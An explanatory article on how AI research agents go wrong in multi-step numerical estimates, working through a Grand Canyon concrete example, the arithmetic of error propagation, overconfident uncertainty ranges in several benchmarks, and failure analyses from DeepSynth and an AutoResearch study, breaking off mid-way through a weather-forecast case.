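# How AI research agents fail at multi-step numerical estimates

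## What is a multi-step estimate, and how can one go wrong unnoticed?

A multi-step estimate is a figure for an unknown quantity, calculated from other figures, some of them published and some guessed. Engineers and analysts have long made such estimates when nobody has measured the quantity they need. AI companies now sell systems that do this largely unattended. In these systems, a language model searches the web, reads what it finds, runs calculations and returns a number with some explanation. A mistake in an early figure may go unnoticed because the calculation still produces a result, and that result still looks like something a careful person might have written.

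### The research agent and its loop

A research agent is a language model that searches, reads and runs code in a loop until it gives an answer. OpenAI released a well-known example, deep research, in February 2025. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes a model that reads text, images and PDFs from the web, changes direction in response to what it finds, and analyses data by writing and running Python programs. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), reinforcement learning on hard browsing tasks taught the model to plan a sequence of steps and to backtrack. Five months later, OpenAI combined this research ability with a visual browser and a terminal for running code (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025).

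In a typical pass through the loop, the model reads its context, which is the running text of the user's question, the model's own earlier writing and any tool results so far. It then writes a request, such as a web search. Ordinary software outside the model carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the loop repeats until the model writes an answer instead. The run record is the log of all the searches, tool calls, outputs and written reasoning, and anyone who wants to know how the agent reached a number has to start there.

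The code tool matters most for numerical work. Anthropic's *Code execution tool*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, gives an example in which a short program computes the mean and standard deviation of ten numbers and prints both. The model receives the printed text (5.5 and about 2.87), any error messages, and a return code, where zero means that the program finished without crashing. If the program had printed only the standard deviation, the model would never have received the mean, even though the program had computed it as an intermediate step.

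Some set-ups widen this gap on purpose. Anthropic also lets Claude call its tools from inside a program, so the tools' results go to the program and only the final output reaches the model. Anthropic's *Advanced tool use* says this keeps unneeded data out of the model's context. A ten-megabyte log file, for example, would otherwise take up space there when the model needs only a summary of the errors in it.

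### What makes a number an estimate

An agent can look up the volume of the Grand Canyon without having to estimate it. The National Park Service's *Park Statistics* lists it as 4.17 trillion cubic metres, so anyone who doubts the agent's figure can check it there. The published figure is itself an estimate, but someone else made it. An exact calculation can be checked in a different way. A school word problem supplies every quantity the pupil needs and has one answer, which the teacher can prove.

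In *How Much Coffee Was Consumed During EMNLP 2019?*, Kalyan, Kumar and colleagues (2021) collected about a thousand Fermi problems, which are estimation questions named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. They define these as questions that people can answer only approximately, because precise computation is "either impractical or impossible". The solver has to decide which inputs are needed, then find or recall them.

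A decomposition breaks an unknown quantity into factors or terms that someone can look up or guess. In one example from Kalyan and colleagues, the question is how much water a school uses in a week. The solution multiplies 7 days by 18 litres per student per day by 516 students to get 65,016 litres. The trailing digits of that answer are meaningless because the 18 and the 516 are inexact, even though the multiplication is exact.

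Any factor may itself need to be broken into factors. To estimate how many dump trucks it would take to empty Mount Everest, one needs the volume of the mountain and the volume of a truck, and each of these must also be estimated. There is more than one correct way to break down the problem. Someone who knew Mount Rainier better could estimate the trucks needed for Rainier and multiply by the ratio of Everest's volume to Rainier's. Every number found or computed on the way to the final answer is an intermediate value.

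This freedom makes mistakes hard to detect. A reader can catch a wrong sum by redoing the arithmetic and a wrong lookup by checking the source, but may have nothing to check a wrong estimate against. Even the reference answer, which an evaluation treats as correct, is an estimate. Sentinel's *REALFP* (2026), a rerun of the 2021 questions on a newer model, warns reviewers that some of the old reference answers are wrong, including one based on the wrong physics formula. Renda, Ross and Andreas, who built OpenEstimate, a benchmark of uncertain quantities, observe that most evaluations of language models are limited to problems with well-defined answers.

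### A year's concrete in the Grand Canyon

If humanity poured a year's worth of concrete into the Grand Canyon, how much of the canyon would it fill? Sentinel (2026) includes this question in a benchmark of 29 estimation problems, and publishes an unnamed language model's full response next to a reference calculation, on a page dated 19 May 2026. The model answered from memory without searching, so the case shows the arithmetic of a failed estimate but not how a web agent works. It is a useful example because every step is shown and anyone can redo it with a calculator.

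Both calculations are short programs in Squiggle, a language for computing with uncertain quantities. In Squiggle, a range such as "300 to 400" means a lognormal distribution with a 5% chance of a value below 300 and a 5% chance of a value above 400. Its median is the geometric mean of the two ends, √(300 × 400) ≈ 346. Medians of such ranges multiply and divide like ordinary numbers, so readers can follow the median through each calculation by hand.

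The reference calculation starts from cement, the powder that binds sand and stone into concrete. The world makes 4.0 to 4.2 billion tonnes of cement a year, with a median of 4.10 billion. A cubic metre of concrete contains 300 to 400 kilograms of cement, or roughly 350. Dividing annual cement production by the amount in each cubic metre gives 11.8 billion cubic metres of concrete. Dividing that by the canyon's volume of 4.17 trillion cubic metres gives 0.0028, or 0.28 per cent.

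The model started from the mass of the concrete itself. It wrote that it had seen estimates of 4 to 5 billion tonnes a year, and its program used a range of 2.5 to 7 billion, with a median of 4.18 billion. It divided this by the density of concrete, 2.4 tonnes per cubic metre, to get 1.74 billion cubic metres. It estimated the canyon's volume by multiplying a length of about 450 kilometres by a width of about 15 and a depth of about 1.5, and then by a factor of 0.3 to 0.5 to allow for the sloping sides. That gave 3.76 trillion cubic metres, so a year's concrete would fill about 0.00046 of the canyon.

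| Step (medians) | Reference | Model | Model ÷ reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting mass | 4.10 billion t of cement | 4.18 billion t of "concrete" | – |
| Mass per m³ of concrete | 346 kg of cement | 2,400 kg of concrete | – |
| Volume of concrete | 11.8 billion m³ | 1.74 billion m³ | 0.15 |
| Volume of canyon | 4.17 trillion m³ | 3.76 trillion m³ | 0.90 |
| Fraction filled | 0.0028 | 0.00046 | 0.16 |
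| 90% range | 0.0025 to 0.0033 | 0.00024 to 0.00088 | – |

Estimating the canyon's volume looks like the hard part, and the model did it well. A box with the National Park Service's average dimensions for the canyon would hold about 11.4 trillion cubic metres, and the real canyon, with its sloping sides, fills 36% of that. The model's median figure for this share was 39%, and its volume estimate was only 10% low.

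The estimate of the concrete's volume was 6.8 times too low. The estimate of the canyon's volume was also slightly too low, and dividing by it raised the answer. This cancelled a small part of the concrete error, leaving the final fraction about six times too low. The log error, which is the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value, is −0.79 if the reference is taken as the true value. A log error of −1 would mean the estimate was ten times too low.

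The model's stated uncertainty gave no sign of the error. The top of its 90% range, 0.00088, is less than a third of the reference answer. This is one example of the overconfidence named in the title of *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025), which tests the ranges that models give on Fermi questions. In its prose, the model widened its range for concrete to 2 to 8 billion tonnes, to be "a bit more generous with uncertainty", but its program used the narrower 2.5 to 7. Both ranges are far below the weight of the world's concrete at the reference volume, which is about 28 billion tonnes.

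Other sources support the reference, within limits. The Global Cement and Concrete Association, an industry body, reports 14.0 billion cubic metres of concrete for 2020 in its net-zero roadmap (GCCA, 2021), which would fill 0.0034 of the canyon. Benjamin Skuse, in *Physics World*, puts annual use at about 30 billion tonnes, or 0.0030 of the canyon at the model's own density. Hatfield (2026), in *Cement*, the US Geological Survey's annual summary, estimates 3.8 billion tonnes of cement for 2025, which gives a lower fraction of 0.0026. The industry body's figure falls just outside the reference's 90% range, so that range is probably somewhat too narrow. Even against the lowest of these figures, the model's answer is more than five times too low.

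### Where the factor of six came from

The model's figure of 4 to 5 billion tonnes of "concrete" is very close to the true figure for cement, which suggests that it mistook cement for concrete. Nothing in its response confirms this, but two of its other remarks are consistent with it.

The model guessed that China alone makes 2 to 3 billion tonnes of concrete. That range fits China's cement output, which was 2.4 billion tonnes in 2020 and 2.5 billion in 2021, according to Ritchie's *China uses as much cement in two years as the US did*. The model also recalled that China had used more concrete in a few recent years than the United States did in the whole twentieth century. This common comparison is about cement. Ritchie worked through it with Geological Survey data, which show that the United States consumed 4.4 billion tonnes of cement between 1900 and 1999. But the comparison also circulates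 as a claim about concrete. *China Used More Concrete In 3 Years Than The U.S.*, a Forbes item that the Coalition for a Prosperous America reposted, gives the American total as 4.5 billion tonnes of concrete. So the model may have confused the two materials, or it may have been trained on text that already confused them.

A search might not have corrected the error. *2.6 Cement*, a page from the International Renewable Energy Agency, gives current world production of *concrete* as 4.9 billion tonnes, which is about right for cement but far too small for concrete. An agent that used this figure with the usual density and the official canyon volume would compute 4.9 ÷ 2.4 ÷ 4,170 ≈ 0.00049, almost exactly the model's wrong answer, but with respectable citations for both the concrete and canyon figures. It would get the right answer if it happened to find the *Physics World* article first.

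One multiplication would have exposed the slip in either case. At 350 kilograms of cement per 2,400-kilogram cubic metre, cement makes up about 15% of concrete by mass. The model's 4.18 billion tonnes of concrete would then need only 0.61 billion tonnes of cement a year worldwide, but Hatfield estimates that China alone made 1.7 billion tonnes in 2025. The check doesn't need an accurate percentage. The American Cement Association's *Cement & Concrete FAQ* gives cement's share as 10 to 15% by *volume*, and mistakenly applying that range to mass would give 0.42 to 0.63 billion tonnes, still far below China's output.

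Other checks would not have caught the error. The model began by noting that the world has about 8 billion people but never used the number. Dividing its estimate by that number would have given about half a tonne of concrete per person per year. The real figure is around three and a half tonnes, but half a tonne sounds plausible because few people know how much concrete the world uses per person.

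The model appeared to check its concrete figure by adding 2 to 3 billion tonnes for China to 2 to 3 billion for the rest of the world, and the total agreed with the figure it had recalled. But if the Chinese figure was also for cement rather than concrete, the agreement did not support the concrete figure. The model checked the canyon's volume better, by multiplying the dimensions and comparing the product with a recalled volume of around 4,000 cubic kilometres. Those are different ways of estimating the same quantity, so when they agree there is some reason to trust the result.

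### Three failures in one short calculation

An *unprinted intermediate* is an intermediate value that a program computes but never writes out where the agent or a reader can see it. The model's program computed volumes for the concrete and the canyon but printed only the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles of the final fraction. The 1.74 billion cubic metres in the table above comes from a recomputation. A reader can still find rough ranges for both volumes in the prose, which the model wrote before the code. But the response ends with the program, so the model finished writing before it could see even the three percentiles.

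A *silent error* is a mistake that produces a normal-looking result and no error message. The program here is valid, and a check of its units would have passed, because cement and concrete are both weighed in tonnes, and dividing tonnes by tonnes per cubic metre gives cubic metres. The later steps were also correct, but they started from a volume that was too low, so the fraction came out too low. This is called error propagation, when a mistake in one step carries into the steps that depend on it. The final estimate, "somewhere in the ballpark" of a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of the canyon, looks no odder than the right answer would have.

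An *unchecked inconsistency* arises when a value conflicts with a constraint and nobody compares the two. A constraint is any fact that the value must agree with, such as a unit, a total, a physical limit or a second source. A plausibility check is that comparison, made before the value is used in the next step. In this case the constraint was cement's share of concrete. The model never mentioned that share, and its response doesn't show whether it could have recalled it if asked.

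These are separate problems that need different fixes. Printing the intermediate values makes a plausibility check possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it. The model wrote "1.25-2.5 billion cubic meters of concrete", which was several times too low, and moved on to the canyon. Not showing the values does no harm when they are right, but a reader who has only the final fraction and doesn't rerun the code has no volume to check.

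A final number can also be close to the reference answer when the steps behind it are wrong. In 2021, Kalyan and colleagues trained T5, a small language model, on Fermi problems. One problem was to estimate how many people are in the air over Europe at any moment. The reference solution takes 6.7% of 1.27 million airborne people and gets 85,090. T5 assumed 10,000 people were airborne, multiplied by "around 10 stations in Europe", and got 100,000. The decomposition is nonsense and the count of people in the air is more than a hundred times too low, but the answer scored 0.98 out of 1 on the benchmark's measure of closeness to the reference answer.

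## How far does one wrong input move the final number?

The effect of a wrong input depends on the arithmetic that follows it. An input that is 20% too high can leave the final number almost unchanged, raise it by 20%, or triple it.

### Products, sums and differences

Most Fermi estimates are chains of multiplication and division, so the log error of an estimate a × b ÷ c is the log error of a, plus that of b, minus that of c. A factor that is three times too high makes the product three times too high, whether the factor is large or small and whether it enters at the first step or the last. Powers enlarge the error further. Cubing a number triples its log error, so someone who computes the volume of a sphere from twice its true diameter gets eight times the true volume.

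A wrong input moves a sum less than it moves a product. The relative error of a total is the sum of each term's relative error multiplied by that term's share of the true total. Suppose a town uses 100 units of water a year: 70 in homes, 25 in industry and 5 in parks. Overestimating the homes by 20% raises the total by 14%, while overestimating the parks by 20% raises it by only 1%. A term's small share limits how far an underestimate can move the total, but an overestimate has no such limit. Recording the parks' use a thousand times too low reduces the total by about 5%, but recording it a thousand times too high puts the parks alone at 5,000 units and makes the total about 51 times its true value.

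Subtraction magnifies relative errors. The difference between 100 and 90 is 10, but if the 100 is 5% too high, the result is 105 − 90 = 15, which is 50% too high. In general, subtracting B from A multiplies A's relative error by A ÷ (A − B), which is 10 in this case. If the 100 is 12% too low, the result is −2, which turns a surplus into a deficit. Profits, trade balances and net migration are all differences of this kind, so they can be useless even when both inputs are accurate to within a few per cent. An agent may introduce such errors by taking the two numbers from sources that define them slightly differently.

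Real estimates mix these operations, so the size of an input's error is a poor guide to how much it changes the final number. A quick way to find the inputs that affect the result most is to double them one at a time and rerun the calculation.

### Many small errors and one slip

Suppose an estimate multiplies six factors, and each has a random base-10 log error with a standard deviation of 0.15, so it is typically off by a factor of about 1.4 in either direction. If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard deviation of the total is √6 × 0.15 ≈ 0.37, or a factor of 2.3. If all six errors were 0.15 in the same direction, the total would be 0.9, or a factor of eight. Independent errors partly offset one another, which is why a chain of rough guesses can come surprisingly close to the true value.

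A slip moves the final number far more than ordinary scatter does. Mistaking a figure in thousands for one in millions adds 3 to the log error, about eight times the combined scatter of all six factors. With the usual scatter on top, the answer would typically be 430 to 2,300 times too high. Even if the other five factors were exactly right, it would still be roughly 1,000 times too high.

Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) ran into a slip like this in *OPENESTIMATE*, when they asked language models for probability distributions over unpublished statistics. They left Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, out of their analysis because it mishandled units, which made its average error orders of magnitude larger than the other models'. Their instructions to the models also warn about a mistake with the lognormal distribution, whose parameter μ is the natural logarithm of the median. A model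 that enters μ = 30 to represent a median of 30 dollars has instead given a median of e³⁰ dollars, or about 10 trillion, which is a log error of 11.6.

Splitting an estimate into twelve factors instead of six raises the random scatter only from 0.37 to 0.52, but it doubles the number of places where the agent can get a unit or a definition wrong. The finer breakdown helps only if the agent knows the extra factors much better than the quantity they replace.

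### Errors that cancel

Two mistakes in a product can partly cancel. If one factor is three times too low and another is two and a half times too high, the result is only 17% too low, which most people would call a good Fermi estimate. Fixing only the first mistake makes the answer worse, because it is then two and a half times too high. In the Grand Canyon estimate, correcting only the canyon's volume would have made the answer slightly worse.

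Errors cancel more reliably when the same wrong value enters the calculation twice. If an agent converts both revenue and cost with the same wrong exchange rate, their ratio is still correct, and their difference is off by the same percentage as the rate. If it uses two different wrong rates, the ratio is wrong, and the percentage error in the difference can be larger than in either rate.

When errors cancel exactly, the final number is correct, but the intermediate values are still wrong. A later calculation that reuses one of them includes its full error.

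### What a check at each step would buy

A simple model shows why checking along the way matters more in longer estimates. Suppose each of n steps goes wrong with probability p, and a check catches and repairs a share d of the mistakes. Each step then leaves an unrepaired mistake with probability p(1 − d), so the chance that no mistakes remain in the result is (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ.

| Steps, with p = 0.05 | No checks | Checks catch half (d = 0.5) | Checks catch 80% (d = 0.8) |
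|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.74 |

The 5% and 80% are illustrative figures, not measurements. "Clean" means that no mistakes remain, but an estimate with mistakes can still give a good final answer if they are harmless or cancel out. The formula also leaves out false alarms, where a check replaces a correct value with a worse one.

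The bigger assumption is that errors are independent, so a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another. But if an agent misreads the question at the start, every step may go wrong together. Clustering errors this way leaves more runs error-free but puts more errors in the runs that fail. In the extreme case, where all ten steps fail together 5% of the time and otherwise all succeed, 95% of runs are error-free, well above the 60% in the table, and every step is wrong in the other 5%.

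Checks can also tend to miss the same mistakes, which makes them less useful. If two independent checks each catch 80% of mistakes, together they miss only 4%, and the chance of ten correct steps rises from 0.90 with one check to 0.98 with two. But if the first check misses the other 20% because the model repeats its misconceptions when checking, more checks by the same model catch nothing new, and the chance stays at 0.90.

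Adding a different model helps less than one might hope. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave the same mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have got those problems right. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.1%. The actual rate was about 2.5 times as high (90% interval 1.7 to 3.4), so accounting for pairwise correlations alone underestimated how often all the models failed together. Seventeen cases is a small number, however, and a problem with a faulty reference answer would also count as one that every model missed.

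### Why repeating the estimate may not help

Another safeguard is to run the whole estimate several times and average the results. If the errors of N attempts are independent and centred on zero, the typical error of the average shrinks as 1/√N, so thirty attempts should cut it by about 80%.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this argument in November on the Fermi questions that Kalyan and colleagues collected in 2021. Fifteen open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, gave 2.51 million answers to 529 questions. That is about 350 answers per model to each question, all given before the models saw anyone else's. The authors split the log error of each answer into three parts:

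log error = μ + c + u

Here μ is the model's average bias over all questions, c is the further error it makes every time on this particular question, and u is the variation from one attempt to the next. Averaging over attempts reduces u but doesn't change μ or c.

For the median model, c, the part of the error shared by attempts at the same question, accounted for 0.906 of the variance in errors across the benchmark. Averaging can reduce only the remaining 0.094. Averaging thirty attempts divides that part by thirty, which lowers the total variance from 1 to 0.909, so thirty answers are worth about as much as 1.1 independent ones. On the study's main measure, the absolute log error capped at 5, groups of thirty improved on a single answer by a median of 1.7% and by at most 5.4%. If the same answers had been scattered around the truth on each question, the improvement would have been 74 to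 79%.

Attempts by the same model were almost uncorrelated once the error common to each question was subtracted, so the common error does not show that the attempts copied one another. They were as independent as the averaging argument requires, but they scattered around the wrong value.

Different models also tended to miss the same questions in the same direction. All fifteen overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, so their answers erred towards one or two million. That tendency explained only a median 17% of the variance in c, and the models' errors on individual questions still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after it was removed. Similar training text or badly posed questions could produce such a pattern. Wrong reference answers could too, but only 5.5% of the answers were flagged as suspect, and leaving those questions out changed little.

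Discussion made the models agree without making them right, so their agreement does not confirm an answer. After three rounds in which groups of five saw one another's answers, the spread within a group had fallen by 93%, while the variance of c had changed by a median of less than 1%. For 12 of the 15 models, at least three of the five agents ended up with the same number on at least half of the questions. A software fault showed some agents garbled versions of their peers' numbers, but the result held without those groups. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with groups that each used a single model, but no mixture significantly beat a group made up only of the most accurate model.

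In another of the study's experiments, models listed the factors of an estimate and software multiplied them. The error of the group's answer rose by 0.54 log units, and the share of answers wrong by more than a factor of 100 rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Exact multiplication doesn't correct wrong factors, and the product of several bad guesses can be further off than a single bad guess.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to research agents. The models were small by current standards, had extended reasoning switched off, could write at most 1,024 tokens (several hundred words) and could not search. The paper lists longer reasoning and looking up a reference value for each factor as untested remedies. A good source changes c itself, which averaging cannot do. But if every run finds the same bad page, they will again share an error.

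Results from other 2026 studies are mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on a multiple-choice test, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The test covered law rather than estimation, but it shows the same problem of shared mistakes.

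*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) reports a more hopeful result for agents that analysed data files by writing code. GPT-6 Astra, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B each attempted 45 tasks ten times. On tasks with a single numerical answer, the best attempts came very close to the truth, while the worst were about ten times further off. A minority of attempts produced the large errors, so comparing runs would have exposed many of them. In the full exams, with twelve models and three runs each, a serious numerical miss recurred in all three runs about half the time. Comparing runs therefore seems to catch accidental errors fairly well, but it is a poor check on errors that come from a misconception.

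### Why the stated range rarely gives a warning

Many agents give a range along with the estimate, but when the estimate is a product, there is no reason to expect a slip in one factor to widen that range. The range's width, in log terms, depends on how wide the input ranges are, not on whether they are in the right place. For the six factors above, the 90% range runs from about a quarter of the central estimate to about four times it. A thousandfold slip in one factor moves the whole range by a factor of a thousand, but the agent still reports an uncertainty of about a factor of four.

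So even input ranges that reflect the real uncertainty would miss the slip, and the ranges models give are usually too narrow. In October 2025, *LLMs are Overconfident* introduced FermiEval, a set of 500 test questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, with reference answers as powers of ten. The main test used small commercial models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On average, their 99% ranges contained the reference answer only about 65% of the time.

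Asking for more certainty did little to raise the share of answers covered. GPT-4o-mini's 90% ranges covered 63% of the answers, its 95% ranges 59% and its 99% ranges 64%. The paper's proposed explanation is a "perception tunnel", in which the model works from a slice of its full distribution on each query and treats the slice as the whole. If the slice holds 65% of the probability, asking for more certainty won't raise coverage much above 65%. This fits the flat results, though the experiment did not test it directly. It also fits the finding that GPT-4o-mini's probabilities for each possible answer reflected more uncertainty than the ranges it stated. Building ranges from those probabilities, instead of asking the model for a range, raised coverage at the 99% level to 90%.

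Ranges that are too narrow on average could still be useful if they were wider for the worse estimates. OpenEstimate, the 2025 benchmark with the unit slip, tested this on 178 statistics from a health survey, job listings and company finance data. A typical question asks for the mean weight of adults who have diabetes and also meet one or two other conditions, which nobody is likely to have published. The models included o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3-235B, and their estimates were roughly as good as estimates from five random records in the data. Wider distributions went with larger errors in the health data, but the link was unreliable in the job and finance data. For company finance, the models were more confident and less accurate than an estimate from five records.

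These models are now old, so it matters whether newer ones do better. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) put 400 similar questions about health, personality and jobs to eleven models. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closest to the situation of a research agent, because its models could search about 320,000 news articles before forecasting a number, such as the size of a market deficit. CausalDS also scored ranges, but for effects that agents had to estimate from data.

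| Test | Models | Stated level | Share of ranges that contained the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs are Overconfident*, October 2025 | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and others | 99% | about 65% |
| Hobor and colleagues, April 2026 | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and others | 95% | 9 to 44%, depending on model and reasoning effort |
| Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro (best), GPT-5.4, DeepSeek v3.2 (worst) and others | 90% | 79.1%, 75.3% and 61.5% for the models named |
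| Leban and colleagues, July 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and eleven others | 95% | 39% overall, 46% for GPT-6 Astra |

The percentages depend heavily on how hard the questions are, so the table cannot show whether models are improving. Within a single test, newer and larger models usually did better, as Qin and Andriushchenko found across the OpenAI, Anthropic and Google families. But in all four tests, the ranges contained the correct answer much less often than their stated confidence level implied.

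Searching does not guarantee better ranges. In QuantSightBench, coverage was about 86% when a model stopped after one round of searching and 65% when it took five, probably because harder questions need more searches and the models did not widen their ranges enough to match. Coverage also fell as answers got larger, from above 80% for most models on answers between 1 and 10 to below 65% for most on answers above 100,000. In a small preliminary test by Hobor and colleagues, with 25 questions from each of four datasets, web search made the estimates worse overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median error more than doubled, while GPT-5.2's roughly halved, though GPT-5.2's improvement was not statistically significant.

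CausalDS offers the best view of how ranges fail. Of the ranges that missed the true answer, 72% were centred close to it but were too narrow, and typically needed to be 2.7 times wider. Another 27% were centred in the wrong place, which is what a slip would produce, and typically needed to be 7.1 times wider. On clean data, 79% of ranges contained the answer, and every miss was centred close to it but too narrow. With the noisiest measurements, 29% of ranges contained the answer, and 39% of the misses were centred in the wrong place.

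Models are not overconfident in every test. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) tested how well models could guess the coefficients of a regression before seeing the data. On a diabetes dataset, the 95% ranges of three models contained 90 to 100% of the true values. On a cancer dataset, the same models' ranges contained only 10 to 40%. Each percentage is based on only ten coefficients, but the gap is large, and a user with a new question would not know which dataset it resembles.

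Conformal prediction, a statistical correction, brings the share of ranges that contain the true answer close to the stated level. It measures how badly the model's ranges miss on questions with known answers, then widens later ranges to compensate. It worked in FermiEval and, for most combinations of model and dataset, in the tests by Hobor and colleagues. It needs solved questions similar to the new one, which someone making a one-off estimate seldom has. It also widens the ranges of both sound and faulty estimates, so the reader still can't tell from a range which number is wrong.

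## How often does an early error survive to the answer?

An agent that makes an early mistake can still recover. It may find a second source that disagrees, or its program may crash and force it to look again. To measure how often early errors survive, researchers would have to count them in a set of runs and see how many still distort the final answer. The closest thing to such a rate comes from the DeepSynth benchmark, where the step after a failed step also failed 91 to 100% of the time. That figure supports a much weaker conclusion than it seems to, because it measures failure at the next step rather than errors that reach the final answer.

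### What DeepSynth asks of an agent

*A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis* (Paul, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) contains 120 questions whose answers can't be looked up directly. One asks how many months of each year from 2001 to 2020 had more people leaving New Zealand than arriving. Another asks which Southeast Asian countries' exports of telecommunication and computer services were negatively correlated with the region's total GDP, and asks for the correlation coefficients to two decimal places.

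Sixteen experts wrote the questions, starting from official data and working out an analysis before choosing what to ask. Each question took them about five and a half hours. A second person then answered it independently, and the team kept it only if both answers were identical. On average, a question requires 7.5 intermediate steps and 4.2 web pages. The experts also wrote out their steps, so testers can grade the intermediate values as well as the answer, though there may be other ways to reach the same answer.

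An answer is a set of labelled values, such as one count for each year. The strictest score, exact match, requires every value to be right. The F1 score gives partial credit by combining the share of the model's values that are right with the share of the reference values it found. A third score comes from a language model acting as a judge, which is instructed to accept a margin of 1 to 5.5 percentage points. In one of the paper's worked examples, the judge gives full marks to an answer with 3.6 in place of 4.5, which is 20% too low.

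Even so, scores were poor. The August 2025 version of OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best F1, 8.97 out of 100. It got three of the 120 tasks entirely right, and its judge score was 17.5. GPT-5.2-Pro, tested without tools in February 2026, had an F1 of 8.70.

Two annotators read 32 failed runs by OWL, an open-source agent, with GPT-4.1 as its model. In 15 runs the agent never reached the right source or the right part of it. In 16 it had the right information but drew a wrong conclusion. Four runs gave no answer, and four had technical faults. Some runs had more than one of these problems. In one run the agent found the correct website but could not use its database form, then tried to download the data from an address that did not exist.

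The experimenters also gave some models the experts' steps, without the values, to see how much a good decomposition would help.

| Model | F1, question only | F1, with steps | Exact match, question only | Exact match, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.46 | 9.36 | 0% | 5.0% |
| o3 | 3.29 | 12.87 | 0% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.25 | 10.40 | 0% | 7.5% |
| smolagents (an agent using GPT-4.1) | 3.75 | 10.50 | 2.5% | 10.0% |

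Paul and colleagues conclude that the models lack planning ability, but most of the difficulty lay in finding the values and computing with them. Even when given the steps, every system got at least one value wrong on 90% or more of the tasks. The steps clearly helped, although a description of a step may also hint at which source or definition to use.

Repeated runs gave very different answers. On a set of development tasks, at least one of five smolagents runs satisfied the judge on about a quarter of the tasks (the paper gives both 25.0% and 27.5%), but a majority vote among the five was right on only 5%. So when the agent could get an answer right, its wrong runs usually outvoted the right one. In Fortuna and Bertalanič's study, by contrast, the small models' attempts clustered around the same wrong value. A user who ran the smolagents agent five times would at least see that the answers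 disagreed, but would have no way to tell which one was right.

### Does one failed step cause the next?

To test propagation, Paul and colleagues had three models write out a result after each step of 40 tasks. They compared each result with the experts' value and counted the step as failed if its F1 was below 50.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
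| F1, GPT-5.2 with web search | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| F1, GPT-4.1 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.5 |
| F1, DeepSeek-R1 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
| Failure rate after a failed step (average) | – | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

The models failed almost every time from the third step on, so this result doesn't prove the researchers' claim that early retrieval failures "cascade irrecoverably" through the rest of the work. A step needs an F1 of at least 50 to pass, so a mean F1 of 3.9 means that at most 7.8% of the steps passed. Calculated this way, DeepSeek-R1 failed at least 92% of its third steps, GPT-4.1 at least 93% and GPT-5.2 at least 99%, whatever had happened in the earlier steps. A model might have failed the third step just as often after a perfect second step.

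Only at step 2 could the failure rate after a failed previous step be much higher than the average failure rate. By the same bound, the average failure rate at step 2 is at least 83%, compared with 97% after a failed first step. Even a real gap there would not prove that the error passed from one step to the next, because both steps can fail for the same reason. For example, a model that cannot find New Zealand's migration tables will fail every step that needs them.

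The final answers fit a cascade even less well, because they scored far higher than the late steps they supposedly depend on. One possible reason is that some models took a different route from the experts. Another is that the mix of tasks changes across the table, since only long tasks have a sixth step but every task has a final answer. The scoring in this test was also lenient about format, which may partly explain why GPT-4.1 got 18.5 here but only 1.81 in an ordinary run on the development tasks.

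Two of the three models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, had no web access, so their first step mostly tested whether they could recall an official statistic. GPT-5.2 could search, but it had the lowest step scores. It often identified the right database and then reported that it could not read it, because the page needed JavaScript or the data came as a spreadsheet. The scoring treats such a report the same as a wrong number, although the report tells a user that the step failed and a wrong number does not.

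A better experiment would run the same step twice for the same model and task, once with the model's own wrong value from the previous step and once with the correct one. If the model did much better with the correct value, the difference would show how much the inherited error hurt performance. If it failed both times, it could not do the step even with correct input. The testers should also record whether each result follows from its starting value, which would separate sound arithmetic on a bad input from a new mistake.

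### An error that outlived its repair

Another way to look for surviving errors is to read the full record of each run. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 tasks based on published science to eight agents, running on models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They kept the logs, programs and data files from all 800 runs. An AI judge that could open and rerun those files labelled each run with whichever of 45 failure patterns it found.

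In 190 of the 800 runs (24%), the judge found that a minor early error had grown into a failure of the later work. It raised the same problem with reservations in another 134 runs. The number of clear cases ranged from 14 in 100 runs for Opus 4.8 to 36 in 100 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The count leaves out early errors that agents made and then fixed, so it is not a survival rate either.

In one case, an agent using Qwen3.7-Max was comparing weather forecasts from Aurora, an AI model, with those from HRES, a conventional forecasting system. It needed the typical error of the five-day forecasts for the height of a particular pressure level, calculated as a root-mean-square over time and the globe, weighted by latitude. The data formed a block of 727 times by 240 longitudes by 121 latitudes.

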